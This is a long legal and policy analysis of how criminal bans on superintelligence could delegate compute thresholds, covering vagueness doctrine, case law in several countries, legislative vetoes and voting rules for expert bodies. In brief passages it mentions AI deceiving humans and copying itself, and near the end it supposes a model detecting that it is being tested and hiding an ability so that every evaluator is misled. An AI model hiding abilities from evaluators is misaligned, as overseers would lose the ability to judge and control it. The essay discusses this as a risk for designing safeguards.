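A prosecution over a dirt bike could still lead to a separate rule on delegation for crimes. The Cato Institute's *Pheasant v. United States* recounts that Gregory Pheasant allegedly violated a regulation by riding a dirt bike without a taillight on federal land. A trial judge dismissed the charge, ruling that Congress had given the Interior Department too much freedom to create crimes. According to JD Supra's *The White Collar Appeal*, an appeal panel reversed the dismissal in 2025 and refused to apply a stricter test to criminal regulations.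 When the Ninth Circuit (2025) declined to rehear the case, a dissent argued that Congress itself must define at least the criminal act and the penalty.

The government first chose not to answer Pheasant's petition, but the Court then requested a response, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Gregory W. Pheasant, Petitioner v. United States* (2026). The justices were due to consider the petition privately on 28 September 2026. In June they had declined to hear a company's challenge to limits on refrigerants, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Skips Challenge to Federal Agency Power* (2026), but that case did not depend on the special position of criminal law.

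If the dissent's view prevailed, a statute that banned training a model above 10^25 FLOP would be safe because Congress would have defined the act, but a statute that banned exceeding a limit set by an agency probably would not. Congress could reduce the risk by writing the first limit into the Act, so that at least part of the ban would survive if a court struck down the power to change it.

### Clear enough to obey

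Even if an agency has the power to write a criminal rule, the rule is void under the American vagueness doctrine if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it gives police and prosecutors so little guidance that they can enforce it arbitrarily. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that supports Pheasant, finds it inconsistent that courts limit prosecutors' discretion more strictly than that of the officials who write the rules.

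A numerical limit on training compute would rarely be vague, as long as the annex explained how to count it. Vagueness becomes a problem when legislators try to stop people from getting around a list. In 1986 Congress extended the strictest drug controls to "analogues", unlisted drugs whose structure and effects are substantially similar to those of a listed one. An AI law could likewise cover any training method "substantially similar" to one in the annex.

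In 1992 a federal judge in Colorado dismissed charges over an alleged drug analogue after the government's own scientists disagreed about whether it was similar enough to a controlled drug. The judge reasoned that defendants could hardly be expected to know the answer. AI researchers would probably disagree more often than chemists about whether two systems are similar enough, because they have no equivalent of a molecular diagram to compare.

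The Supreme Court considered analogues in *McFadden v. United States* (2015). Stephen McFadden had sold "bath salts", stimulants that were not on any schedule at the time. The Court ruled that prosecutors must prove either that the defendant knew the law controlled the drug, even without knowing which drug it was, or that the defendant knew the features that made it an analogue, even without knowing that analogues were illegal. The Court added that this requirement eases concerns about vagueness because it protects people who had no idea what they were selling.

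For an AI ban, the second way is more useful. Prosecutors could convict an engineer who knew a run would use 5 × 10^24 FLOP, without proving that the engineer had read the latest annex. Someone who honestly believed the run was a tenth of that size would go free.

### When an agency stretches the words

Agencies sometimes widen a crime by reinterpreting an existing definition rather than adding to a list. US law restricts machine guns, which it defines as weapons that fire more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger". A bump stock lets a rifle slide back and forth so that the trigger bumps rapidly against the shooter's finger. The federal firearms agency had told manufacturers more than ten times that bump stocks were not machine guns. After a gunman used bump stocks to murder about 60 people in Las Vegas in 2017, the agency reversed itself and gave owners 90 days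 to destroy or surrender them or face up to ten years in prison.

In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the agency had gone beyond the definition, because the trigger still moved once for each shot. Two weeks later, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Court ended deference to agencies' reasonable interpretations of ambiguous laws, so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

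*Loper Bright* still allows Congress to delegate a decision openly. Judges then check that the agency has stayed within its powers and reasoned properly, but they may read those powers narrowly. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers’ Research* notes that Justice Kagan cited *Loper Bright* when she interpreted the FCC's powers in the 2025 telephone case. Arguments about deference have since spread to sentencing. Law360's *Could A Criminal Sentencing Case Upend Loper Bright?* reports that Justice Gorsuch worried deferring to the commission that writes federal sentencing guidelines would leave "a pretty big hole" in the new rule, although other justices seemed less troubled.

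The American superintelligence bill lists the ability to deceive humans as a precursor characteristic. If Congress didn't say who decides how much deception counts, the new department could publish its view, but a judge could reject it even after companies had relied on it for years. If Congress expressly told the department to set the level by regulation and gave it criteria, a judge would have much less reason to intervene.

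### Foreseeability in Europe

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids punishment for an act that was not a crime when the person committed it. The European Court of Human Rights reads this as also requiring criminal laws to be clear. In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the case of a Jehovah's Witness convicted of trying to convert a neighbour, it held that people must be able to learn from the law's wording, with the help of court decisions if necessary, which acts will make them liable. The court found that the Greek law met this standard but that the conviction violated the man's freedom of religion.

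*Cantoni v. France* (1996) made the standard easier for governments to meet when the defendant is a professional. Michel Cantoni managed a supermarket that sold products such as vitamin C and hydrogen peroxide. French law reserved the sale of medicines to pharmacists, but its definition of a medicine was general, and French courts had disagreed about such products. The Strasbourg court upheld his conviction, reasoning that a person running a business could take legal advice and should take special care to assess the risks. A large AI company would therefore struggle to defend itself by saying that an annex was hard to read, though a student who trained models at home would have a better case.

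The court addressed delegated definitions more directly in 2020, when Armenia's Constitutional Court asked for an advisory opinion on the prosecution of a former president. The charge relied on a criminal provision that referred to the country's constitution to define part of the offence. The court accepted such references in principle, but said that the two texts, read together, must allow people to foresee what is criminal, with legal advice if necessary. It recommended that the criminal provision set out the elements of the offence and refer explicitly to the other text. The text it refers to may not widen the crime. The opinion is not binding, but drafters can use it to test whether an annex makes the general prohibition more precise without extending it.

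Germany's constitution is stricter because it requires parliament itself to decide what people can go to prison for. A German law on beef labelling set a penalty of up to a year in prison for breaking EU labelling rules, but only for breaches that a ministry listed in a regulation. The Constitutional Court struck it down in 2016 because parliament had left the ministry to decide which breaches were crimes.

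In 2020 the same court upheld a similar provision in Germany's food law, which also punished breaches of EU rules that a ministry had listed. This time, parliament had specified that breaching an EU rule could lead to punishment only if the rule's content matched a prohibition that the German statute already described. A reader of the statute could therefore see what kind of conduct was criminal, and the ministry had little to decide beyond identifying the matching rules.

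A superintelligence ban could pass the German test if the statute described the forbidden conduct and the annex only measured it. For example, parliament could forbid training runs large enough to produce specified dangerous abilities, and let an expert body calculate how many operations that takes. If parliament instead forbade "activities listed by the minister", the law would resemble the one on beef. German judges also expect more precision from parliament for heavier penalties, so a law threatening life imprisonment would need to be much clearer than one on food.

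### A ban defined by its outcome

Some campaigners would avoid these problems by replacing the list with a ban on any AI that could cause human extinction. Hernandez (2025), in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, argues that such a law would fail. If only the catastrophe can prove that a system was illegal, nobody will be left to enforce the law. Before then, developers would not know which systems were banned, and each could claim that its own was harmless.

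*What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (tsvibt, 2024) asks whether fuzzy definitions are really a problem, given that the legal system uses them all the time. Courts decide whether a killing was murder or manslaughter without a numerical threshold, for example. Hernandez, replying in part to that paper, argues that society can survive occasional mistakes of that kind, but could not survive a superintelligence ban that companies avoided "80%" of the time, as multinationals do with tax. Hernandez considers nuclear arms control a better model because it uses figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or a missile range of 300 kilometres. On this view, AI law should name precursor abilities, such as an AI copying itself or acquiring resources without human help, and impose strict liability, meaning liability without proof of intent.

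The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks because neither of its figures defines a crime. Inspectors use the 8-kilogram figure to decide how closely to watch a country's plutonium, and the 300-kilometre range comes from a voluntary arrangement on missile exports. The figures do show that officials can agree on numbers for inspection, which is also the purpose of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules.

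In the comments, one reader told Hernandez that most proposals for a ban already use limits on compute or chips, and Hernandez conceded that the criticism applied mainly to campaigners' language. Another wanted to start with a deliberately broad definition and narrow it as knowledge improved, because waiting for a precise one would use up the time left to act. That is a good argument for an updatable annex. It also helps defendants, because a regulator that starts strict and relaxes the rules later never criminalizes a project that was lawful when it began. However, falling compute requirements would push regulators to tighten the numerical limits over time.

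The sharpest disagreement was over catch-all clauses. One reader recalled that the American ban on assault weapons had a detailed list of features that had little to do with how deadly a rifle was. That reader preferred a long list of forbidden activities plus a rule forbidding any new route to superintelligence, with the great powers willing to use force to uphold it. Hernandez thought a ban written this way would fail because company lawyers look for ways around the text. The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that a catch-all can work between governments. It would be much riskier in a criminal court, where judges would have to decide whether an individual could have foreseen that a new method was covered.

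Criminal law has another way to act before harm occurs. In Britain, making explosives in suspicious circumstances is a crime whether or not anything explodes. A law can likewise punish people who try to build a superintelligence or recklessly risk doing so, and ControlAI's draft does both. The draft's definition depends on the damage a system "can" cause, but its main offence covers activities designed to develop such a system. Because it is difficult to prove that an activity was designed for that purpose, the draft also relies on lists.

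Courts have tolerated vaguely defined crimes largely when prosecutors had to prove knowledge, and the strict liability that Hernandez proposes would remove that protection. Strict liability suits civil fines, which Hernandez expects an AI ban to use at first, but combining it with long prison sentences and an annex that changes twice a year would invite a constitutional challenge.

### A life sentence for a listed objective

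These questions are especially serious for clauses 14 and 18 of the British draft. Clause 14 makes it an offence to engage intentionally in activities "falling within the description" of a precursor accelerant, which is a research goal listed in regulations under clause 6 because it would make superintelligence significantly more likely. Clause 18 applies the penalties in clause 17, which are up to life in prison for a person and, for a company, a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

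Suppose the Secretary of State lists the objective of "enabling AI systems to build on skills that they learn after training", and a doctoral student is working on a warehouse robot that remembers which routes were blocked. The student intends to do the research, and clause 14 does not require the student to know about the listing or to want a superintelligence. The draft defines accelerants as objectives but punishes activities, so a judge would first have to decide whether research on one robot falls within a description of a goal. Experts would then argue over whether success would make superintelligence significantly more likely, and the student could hardly predict how either question would be answered.

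To use the defence in Clause 22, defendants must show that they did not intend to take part in activities that might amount to an offence, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A student who meant to do the research and could have found the regulations online might fail the first two conditions.

The penalty provisions also fit together badly. Someone who breaks the minister's rules on precautions for dangerous skills faces only a fine. Clause 17 requires judges to consider an offender's seniority and attempts to reduce the risk, but only when sentencing for offences in Part 2 of the draft. Clause 14 is in Part 3, and it is unclear whether clause 18 applies those considerations to it. Clause 18 also refers to "section 14(1)", although clause 14 has no subsections.

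An American court using the ordinary test would probably accept the delegation, because the requirement that an objective make superintelligence significantly more likely gives the minister at least as much guidance as "imminent hazard to the public safety". The outcome would be less certain under the stricter standard that the Toubys wanted, because the draft has no list of factors for adding an accelerant, no compulsory scientific evaluation and no notice period. Under the Ninth Circuit dissent's rule, the added objectives would fail because Parliament would have set the penalty without defining the prohibited act. The compulsory entry, automated AI research, would be more likely to survive, since the draft itself describes it at length.

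Vagueness would remain a problem even for that entry. It covers AI systems that act with "material autonomy", which includes materially influencing research methods that no person approved before each material stage. A company's coding assistant might qualify if it chooses how to test a new model, and the company would have to guess which stages are material.

A large developer could take advice, as the Strasbourg court expected Cantoni to do, and clause 6 limits what the minister can add. A precise regulation would probably meet Article 7, but the hypothetical one about learning after training might not. The German comparison is less favourable because the minister would choose which research objectives led to prison, much as the ministry chose which labelling offences did. Clause 6 describes the objectives' expected effect on superintelligence but not the conduct.

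British courts could not strike down the Act itself, because Parliament is sovereign. They could declare it incompatible with the Convention, though it would remain in force. But they could quash the minister's regulations. A defendant could also challenge the regulations at trial, a right the House of Lords confirmed in 1998 in the case of a man who had smoked on a train. The Toubys had the same right in America. The government might therefore not learn that an entry was invalid until its first major prosecution collapsed.

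### How to redraft the offence

A better clause 14 could read: "A person commits an offence if, after an entry in the annex takes effect, they carry out an activity that the entry describes, knowing the facts that bring the activity within it." The minister would have to list activities instead of objectives, and the first entry would be in the Act. This wording follows *McFadden* by requiring knowledge of the facts but not excusing ignorance of the law. The knowledge requirement would also give companies a reason not to measure their training runs, so the Act would need a separate duty to keep records of compute.

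Prospective effect protects research that ended before the listing, but not a project that is still under way. Clause 15 of the draft treats each day of a continuing activity as a further offence, so the doctoral student could commit a crime by continuing the same work after the listing takes effect. A 30-day grace period, as in the drug law, would give people time to stop and ask for advice. Legislators could prevent a rush to start new projects during that period by applying it only to existing ones.

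The draft already contains a faster tool for dangerous cases. Under clause 29, the Secretary of State can order a named developer to stop an activity for up to six months if a precursor skill is approaching a level that threatens national security. The developer need not have broken any rule, but the order must give reasons and state exactly what it covers. Disobeying it can lead to two years in prison. Because the developer knows exactly what to stop, an order raises far fewer problems of notice than a general crime that takes effect overnight. If Parliament extended these orders to accelerants, the Secretary of State could halt a worrying project immediately and take longer over the wording of the annex.

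The draft could keep life imprisonment for offences that the Act itself describes and set a lower maximum, say five years, for offences based on entries that the minister adds, until Parliament confirms those entries in a new Act. British drug law makes a similar distinction. Since 2011, ministers have been able to ban a new drug for up to a year, but simple possession of it is not a crime during that time.

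Advance rulings would help with cases that no wording can settle. A researcher would describe a planned project, and the regulator would have to say within a fixed time whether the annex covered it. The bump stock manufacturers had such letters, but the agency later changed its mind and told owners to destroy the products or risk prison. A ruling should therefore protect anyone who described the project honestly, until the regulator withdraws it with notice. If the regulator misses its deadline, the project should have to wait. Otherwise, a developer could get permission for a dangerous training run by submitting more questions than the staff could answer.

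## How legislatures check and overturn delegated thresholds

Courts can strike down a threshold that a minister or agency had no power to set, but they don't decide whether it is a good one. Legislators can judge that, and most laws that delegate power let them overturn the result, but they rarely do. Congress has cancelled at least 43 agency decisions in thirty years, and Britain's House of Commons last rejected a piece of delegated legislation in 1979. These counts are hard to interpret, since a legislature may leave rules alone either because it approves of them or because it can't overturn them.

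### From the one-house veto to the Congressional Review Act

Congress once had an easy way to reverse decisions it had delegated. It often gave agencies power on condition that it kept a "legislative veto", according to the Washington Examiner's *How Congress can claw back its oversight power* (2026). Some laws let one chamber use this veto alone. The House of Representatives did so in 1975 against Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya who had overstayed his visa, after an immigration judge had allowed him to stay.

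In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down the one-house veto by seven votes to two. It held that Congress can change a person's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. Justice White, dissenting, counted nearly 200 statutes with legislative vetoes and argued that the vetoes let Congress delegate power without losing control. The Court soon applied the same rule to vetoes of agency regulations, so a superintelligence law could not let the Senate alone block a new compute limit.

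The Congressional Review Act of 1996 restored part of that control. Agencies must send new rules to Congress, which can cancel a rule by a joint resolution that the president signs. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) explains that the Senate has 60 legislative days to pass such a resolution by a simple majority, without the 60 votes it usually needs to end debate. If Congress adjourns before the period ends, the next Congress gets another 60 days. A new president's party can therefore cancel rules from the previous president's last months.

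Congress cancelled only one rule under the Congressional Review Act in the law's first twenty years. Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act* counts 16 more in Trump's first term, three under Biden and 22 in 2025, for a total of 42. Trump signed another resolution in April 2026, ending a 20-year ban on new mining leases in part of Minnesota, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.J.Res. 140 Signed into Law* (2026). Agencies had submitted 91,730 final rules by June 2025, according to the Pacific Legal Foundation's *The Congressional Review Act*, so Congress has cancelled fewer than one in 2,000.

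The Congressional Review Act is a check on the previous administration much more than on the current one. Presidents seldom sign resolutions that overturn their own administration's rules, as the American Action Forum (2025) points out, and they have vetoed 17 resolutions. Democrats are about to take control of Congress after the November 2026 midterms, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Implications of the Midterms for the Congressional Review Act* (2026) notes. If one of Trump's departments raised a compute limit in 2027, they could pass a resolution against it, but they would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

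### When Congress cancels a limit

After a disapproval, the agency may not issue another rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress specifically authorises it. Suppose a department lowers a compute limit from 10^25 FLOP to 4 × 10^24, and a new Congress cancels the change. Two years later, better training methods make even 10^24 look dangerous. A developer could argue that any lower limit is the same rule with a different number, and the department might then need a new Act to lower the limit. The Regulatory Review mentions a recent appeals court decision that read the restriction narrowly, but judges have not settled its scope. Legislators could avoid the problem by exempting AI thresholds from the restriction.

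Congress also cannot adjust a rule through this procedure. A majority that thought 4 × 10^24 slightly too low could only overturn the new limit and return to 10^25. An agency that revised the limit every six months would make about eight changes in a presidential term, and the last would usually come late enough for a new Congress to overturn it.

The 60 days begin only when the agency submits a rule. Agencies do not submit decisions that they don't regard as rules, so the time for challenging those decisions never runs out. Members of Congress have therefore started asking the Government Accountability Office (GAO), their audit office, whether old decisions were rules. In 2025 Congress used GAO's answers to cancel six land management plans, the oldest from 2022. Congress also cancelled three waivers for California's vehicle emission standards, although GAO and the Senate's adviser on procedure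 had said that the waivers were not rules.

An AI department would probably publish a lot of guidance, for example on how to count FLOP when a developer reuses an older model. A later Congress could cancel that guidance years after companies had planned around it. The Regulatory Review's *Getting the Most Out of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) adds that litigants already argue land plans never lawfully took effect if they were not submitted to Congress. A developer on trial could make the same argument about an unsubmitted counting rule. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) advises agencies to protect such documents by notifying Congress of them.

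Joe Luppino-Esposito of the Pacific Legal Foundation, which has lobbied for wider use of the Act since 2017, sees it as the only way to keep agencies answerable to elected officials. In *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law* (Brugger, 2026), James Goodwin of the Center for Progressive Reform predicted that the practice would grow until it "functionally becomes lawmaking". Luppino-Esposito has a point about accountability, but a short deadline would serve accountability better than a power to reopen decisions decades later.

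### Approval before a change takes effect

Congress could also reverse the default, as the proposed REINS Act would, so that a major rule takes effect only if Congress votes for it (Pacific Legal Foundation, 2025). Major rules are mainly those with an economic effect of at least $100 million a year, which a limit on frontier training runs could easily have. The House has passed versions of the Act several times since 2011, but the Senate has not agreed. These bills would speed up the Senate vote and let the president put an urgent rule into force for 90 days.

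Wisconsin has a similar law for expensive state rules. In 2023 its environmental regulator stopped work on groundwater limits for PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, because the estimated cost was high enough to require the legislature's approval. An approval rule can therefore stop a change before legislators vote on it, though one case cannot show how often this happens.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would apply the same principle to an AI threshold. U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill in September 2025. Developers of "advanced" AI would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing their systems, or pay at least $1 million a day. A system counts as advanced if its training took more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy may propose a different definition by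 rule, but it "shall not go into effect until the Secretary submits the rule to Congress" and Congress enacts "a joint resolution approving the rule".

The bill sets no deadline for that vote and creates no fast track in the Senate, so 41 senators could block a new definition by refusing to end debate. The Secretary must send Congress an oversight plan that includes ways to keep up with more efficient algorithms, and must update it every year. The Secretary could therefore report each year that the 10^26 threshold was out of date without being able to change it.

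In return, the approval rule would stop a president who disliked the law from raising the threshold alone. A definition enacted by Congress would also be safer from the argument that only legislators may define a crime. That protection might justify some delay in a law about testing, but in a ban the old limit weakens while Congress waits, so an approval rule would need at least a fixed date for the vote and a temporary limit until then.

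### Ministers' lists in Parliament

Most British regulations go through the negative procedure, under which either House usually has 40 days to annul them. The Institute for Government calls this a "theoretical veto". MPs have used it six times since 1946, according to the Hansard Society's *End of session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process*. Defeats are also rare under the affirmative procedure, which requires a vote. Hodder Education's *The dangers of delegated legislation* reports a calculation by Lord Judge, a former Lord Chief Justice, that one House or the other had rejected 17 of 170,000 statutory instruments since 1950.

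Part of the reason is that opponents struggle to get a vote. The UK Parliament's *Negative procedure* warns that even the official Opposition is not guaranteed a debate, and an ordinary MP is much less likely to get one. The Hansard Society describes three debates that the Commons scheduled after the 40 days had expired, when MPs could no longer pass an annulment vote that would legally oblige the government to withdraw the regulation.

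The House of Lords has more freedom but hesitates to use it. According to the UK Parliament's *Companion to Standing Orders*, neither House can amend a regulation, and the Commons cannot override a rejection by the Lords. Because peers are unelected, a convention since 1968 has discouraged them from rejecting regulations. When they withheld approval of cuts to tax credits in 2015, the government threatened to limit their powers. In a review for the government, Strathclyde (2015) wrote that the convention had been stretched to breaking point.

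Peers have objected more often to the laws that create these powers. In November 2021, two Lords committees published reports, *Democracy Denied?* and *Government by Diktat*, criticising "skeleton bills", which leave ministers to supply nearly all the policy later. Members cannot judge such a bill properly because they do not know what the regulations will say. When the regulations arrive, members can only accept or reject them whole.

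ControlAI's draft superintelligence bill defines superintelligence and names the compulsory precursor skills, so it is not a skeleton bill. But it leaves some serious matters to the weaker negative procedure. Clause 39 applies that procedure to all regulations unless the draft provides otherwise, which it does for only a few, such as those adding skills. The minister could list another precursor resource, or write the precautions developers must follow, without a vote.

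Breaking those precautions could help to convict someone of the main offence, which can carry a prison sentence. Under clause 8, it can be enough to prove "reckless disregard", an element of that offence, unless there is evidence to the contrary. Clause 20 would also let the minister set the maximum fine for breaking the precautions, again without a vote. The Lords committee that examines delegated powers expects a bill to state the maximum penalty itself or, failing that, to require affirmative approval.

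Clause 6(5) mistakenly refers to itself instead of to the minister's power to add research objectives, and clause 39 makes this error more serious. Read literally, the two clauses would let the minister add an objective without a vote, even though pursuing it could lead to a life sentence. If the error remains in the bill that Sobel presented, a defendant could argue that Parliament obviously meant to require a vote, and a judge might quash the added objective. Correcting one digit before the bill passes would avoid that argument.

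### The European right to object

Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, legislators may let the Commission supplement or amend only the "non-essential elements" of a law. The "essential elements" must stay in the main text, and the law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegated power.

The EU's Court of Justice treats political choices as essential. In 2012 it annulled rules on sea border patrols, made under a similar delegated power, partly because they let guards search ships and detain people. The judges thought legislators themselves had to decide whether to allow such serious interference with people's rights. On that reasoning, an EU ban could probably let the Commission lower a compute limit if the law explained the limit's purpose. The Commission would find it harder to add a new field of research to the ban, because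 deciding which science to forbid is a political choice.

The EU's AI Act attaches safety duties to models above a compute threshold, and Article 97 governs the Commission's power to change that threshold. The power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes this. Either institution can revoke it at any time, although earlier changes stay in force. A new threshold takes effect only if neither institution objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.

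The European Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object to a delegated act, so absences and abstentions help the Commission. In July 2022, Parliament voted on an objection to an act that classified some gas and nuclear projects as sustainable investments. The objection needed 353 votes and got 278, with 328 against.

The European Parliament and the Council have objected to only a few of the more than a thousand delegated acts adopted since the procedure began in 2009. After an objection, the Commission can submit a revised version. Parliament rejected rules on information for small investors in 2016, and the Commission revised them the next year. European legislators can therefore reject a badly chosen threshold without placing the Commission under the lasting restriction that American agencies face after Congress overturns a rule.

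Legislatures do not always object on technical grounds. In 2019 the EU Council unanimously rejected a list of places with weak controls on money laundering. The list included Saudi Arabia and four American territories, and the Saudi and American governments had protested. The United States could put similar pressure on European governments over a compute limit, especially while they depend on American chips.

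### Limits agreed abroad

Unless national law requires a further step, a legislature may have no chance to object if an international body changes the limit. *NRDC v. EPA*, the 2006 appeals court case on methyl bromide, shows what that step can involve. The Montreal Protocol required rich countries to stop making and importing the pesticide by 2005, except for critical uses that the parties approved. For 2005, the parties allowed the United States about 8,900 tonnes, on the understanding that users would draw on existing stocks before companies made more.

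The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that the US Environmental Protection Agency had allowed too much new production given the size of those stocks. Because the court would not enforce the parties' decisions, the agency's rule stood even if it was looser than the international agreement. In the same way, the United States could break a treaty like Scher and colleagues' while its companies obeyed American law.

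Congress had already dealt with this for other changes under the Protocol. The Clean Air Act requires the agency to issue a stricter national timetable for phasing out a chemical if the treaty's timetable becomes stricter. The international body prompts the change, but an American agency makes the rule, takes public comments on it and defends it in court. An AI law could impose the same duty with a deadline of a few weeks. In an emergency, the agency could put its rule into force and take comments later, as the CDC did with its rule on SARS chimeras.

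Britain can apply amendments faster because Parliament can authorise regulations that refer to an international text "as amended from time to time". Under a 2015 change to merchant shipping law, ministers can write rules that update automatically when an international shipping convention changes. Automatic updating would have avoided the eight months Canada needed to apply the Novichok amendment. But Parliament would be agreeing to future limits without seeing them, and under Scher and colleagues' draft Britain would not have a vote on the Executive Council.

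### Whether an unused veto is a real check

A veto can influence rules without being used, if officials change their plans to avoid it. The best evidence comes from the last year of the Biden administration. Its regulatory review office made sure that agencies finished their most important rules before August 2024, because the next Congress could cancel rules issued after that. The office considered that risk before letting any later rule go ahead. The Regulatory Review reports that Congress cancelled only two of the more than 100 major rules issued in that later period, excluding those under consent decrees. Richard Revesz, who co-wrote that analysis, headed the office at the time and has an interest in showing that its approach worked.

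The threat of having rules overturned clearly affected when agencies issued them, but there is less evidence that it improved them. An AI agency could respond in the same way, rushing out a new threshold before an election or postponing one until afterwards, whether or not the timing suited the technology.

Legislators' independence from the executive probably matters more than how often they use the veto. The European Parliament can reject a delegated act without the Commission's consent, so its right to object is a real check even when unused. A British government normally commands a majority in the Commons and controls most of the timetable, which makes the negative procedure a much weaker check. Congress is independent of the president in principle, but without the president's signature it needs two-thirds of both chambers to cancel a rule.

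The time these checks take can be compared with the pace of AI progress. At the central estimate, the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year:

| Procedure | Wait before a new limit applies | Fall in compute needed meanwhile | Legislators' vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK negative procedure | 21 days, by convention | 1.1 times | None required |
| Congressional Review Act, major rule | 60 days | 1.3 times | None required |
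| EU AI Act | Three to six months | 1.6 to 2.4 times | None required |
| S. 2938, if Congress took a year | 12 months | 6 times | Both chambers, with the president's signature |

A tenfold safety margin could absorb any of these delays, but a second year in Congress would exhaust it. The waiting periods are also not always reliable. GAO's *Agencies and Congress Could Improve Implementation of 60-Day Delay for Major Rules* (2026) found that 119 of 462 major rules from the Biden years had effective dates that did not allow the full 60-day wait.

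When British ministers temporarily ban a new drug, the order takes effect at once but lapses after 40 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it. A superintelligence law could use this "made affirmative" procedure whenever a minister lowered the compute limit. During the Covid pandemic, ministers used the procedure so heavily that Parliament sometimes voted on restrictions that ministers had already replaced. If the compute limit changed every six months, each vote would come well before the next revision. If Parliament refused approval, a company that had paused a training run could resume it about six weeks after the order took effect.

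## Voting rules that make limits easier to tighten than to relax

Legislatures usually check changes to a delegated threshold by the same procedure, whether the change tightens or relaxes the limit. A superintelligence ban could instead require more votes to relax a limit than to tighten it. The argument for this is strong if building superintelligence is irreversible and delaying it is not. In a simple voting model, this rule stops nearly all mistaken relaxations, but it is much less effective when the experts share the same mistake. The evidence from treaties is mixed. Whaling countries have failed for decades to lift a ban that takes a three-quarters vote to change, but Japan left the treaty in 2019.

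### Why one mistake may cost more than the other

If an expert body wrongly tightens a compute limit, companies lose time and money, but the body can restore the old limit later. Wrongly relaxing the limit may allow a company to build a system that nobody can control. Smaller mistakes can also be permanent. If the body raises a limit in January and lowers it again in July, the models that developers trained in between will still exist, and people can keep copying any whose weights were published.

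Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed this kind of choice for wilderness that developers could not restore after building on it. Suppose that a dam would bring a net gain of £100 million if the valley has little natural value, and a net loss of £100 million if it has a lot. If a planner puts the chance of little value at 60%, building now is worth £20 million on average, so a planner who ignored the chance to learn more would build. A one-year survey would settle the question, but the delay would reduce the gain to £90 million. Waiting, and then building only if the survey finds little natural value, is worth 0.6 × £90 million, or £54 million, on average.

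The OECD calls the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment "quasi-option value". The argument does not depend on risk aversion, since the planner in the example cares only about the average result.

Relaxing an AI limit corresponds to building the dam. But waiting has this extra value only if people learn something in the meantime. Scher and colleagues suggest that lifting the halt in their draft treaty might require researchers to show a record, over several years, of solving problems in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. It might also require an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. If a ban also slowed the research that could meet these conditions, waiting would be worth less.

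The costs of waiting can also be irreversible, as the OECD points out for policy costs in general. A patient who dies before AI helps to find a cure gains nothing from a later relaxation. The argument for making limits harder to relax is also less clear for small changes. *Information and the concept of option value* finds that some conclusions about irreversible development need modifying when people can choose how much to develop, not only whether to develop. Raising a limit from 10^22 to 2 × 10^22 FLOP is a smaller change than abolishing it, so drafters could reasonably require fewer votes for small increases far below the danger level.

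### Nine experts and three voting rules

Suppose nine experts vote on each change, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that exactly k of them are wrong is

C(9, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(9 − k),

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k experts out of nine. Under simple majority, a wrong relaxation passes if at least five experts are wrong. Adding the probabilities for five to nine gives 9.9%.

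| Votes needed | A wrong change passes | A justified change passes |
|---|---|---|
| Five, in either direction | 9.9% | 90% |
| Seven, to relax | 0.4% | 46% |
| Four, to tighten | 27% | 97% |

The seven-vote rule prevents about 22 of every 23 wrong relaxations that would pass under simple majority, but it blocks more than half of the justified ones. If half of all proposals to relax are wrong, the seven-vote rule does better than simple majority when a wrong relaxation does more than 4.6 times as much harm as a justified one does good. If only one proposal in ten is wrong, the harm must be at least 42 times the benefit. Someone who thinks a wrong relaxation could lead to human extinction will easily accept that the harm is that much larger, but someone who thinks the limit is far below any danger may not.

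Letting four experts tighten the limit is harder to justify. Compared with a simple majority, this rule raises the chance that an unjustified cut passes by 17 percentage points, and the chance that a justified one passes by only 7. If half the proposed cuts are unjustified, the rule is worthwhile only when missing a justified cut does more than 2.3 times as much harm as making an unjustified one.

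Repeated votes strengthen the case for the seven-vote rule. Suppose the body meets twice a year and someone proposes the same unjustified relaxation at every meeting. If the experts made independent errors each time, the proposal would have a 65% chance of passing at least once in five years under simple majority, but a 4% chance under the seven-vote rule. A justified relaxation would take just over two meetings on average to pass under the seven-vote rule, or about 13 months, so the rule delays good changes more often than it prevents them.

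### When the experts make the same mistake

Real experts read the same papers and may rely on the same tests. If a model detects that it is being tested and hides an ability, it could mislead all nine experts at once. A simple way to include this dependence is to assume that in some cases all nine follow the same evidence and vote together, still with a 70% chance of being right, and that in the rest they vote independently, as before.

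| Share of cases in which all nine vote together | None | 20% | 50% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong relaxation passes with five votes | 9.9% | 14% | 20% | 30% |
| Wrong relaxation passes with seven votes | 0.4% | 6% | 15% | 30% |
| Justified relaxation passes with seven votes | 46% | 51% | 58% | 70% |
| Wrong tightening passes with four votes | 27% | 28% | 29% | 30% |

If the experts vote together in only a fifth of cases, the chance that a wrong relaxation gets seven votes rises about fifteenfold. Requiring unanimity would only reduce that chance from 6.3% to 6.0%. Drafters would gain more by making the experts' evidence less uniform, for example by having two laboratories design separate tests and not share them with each other until the vote.

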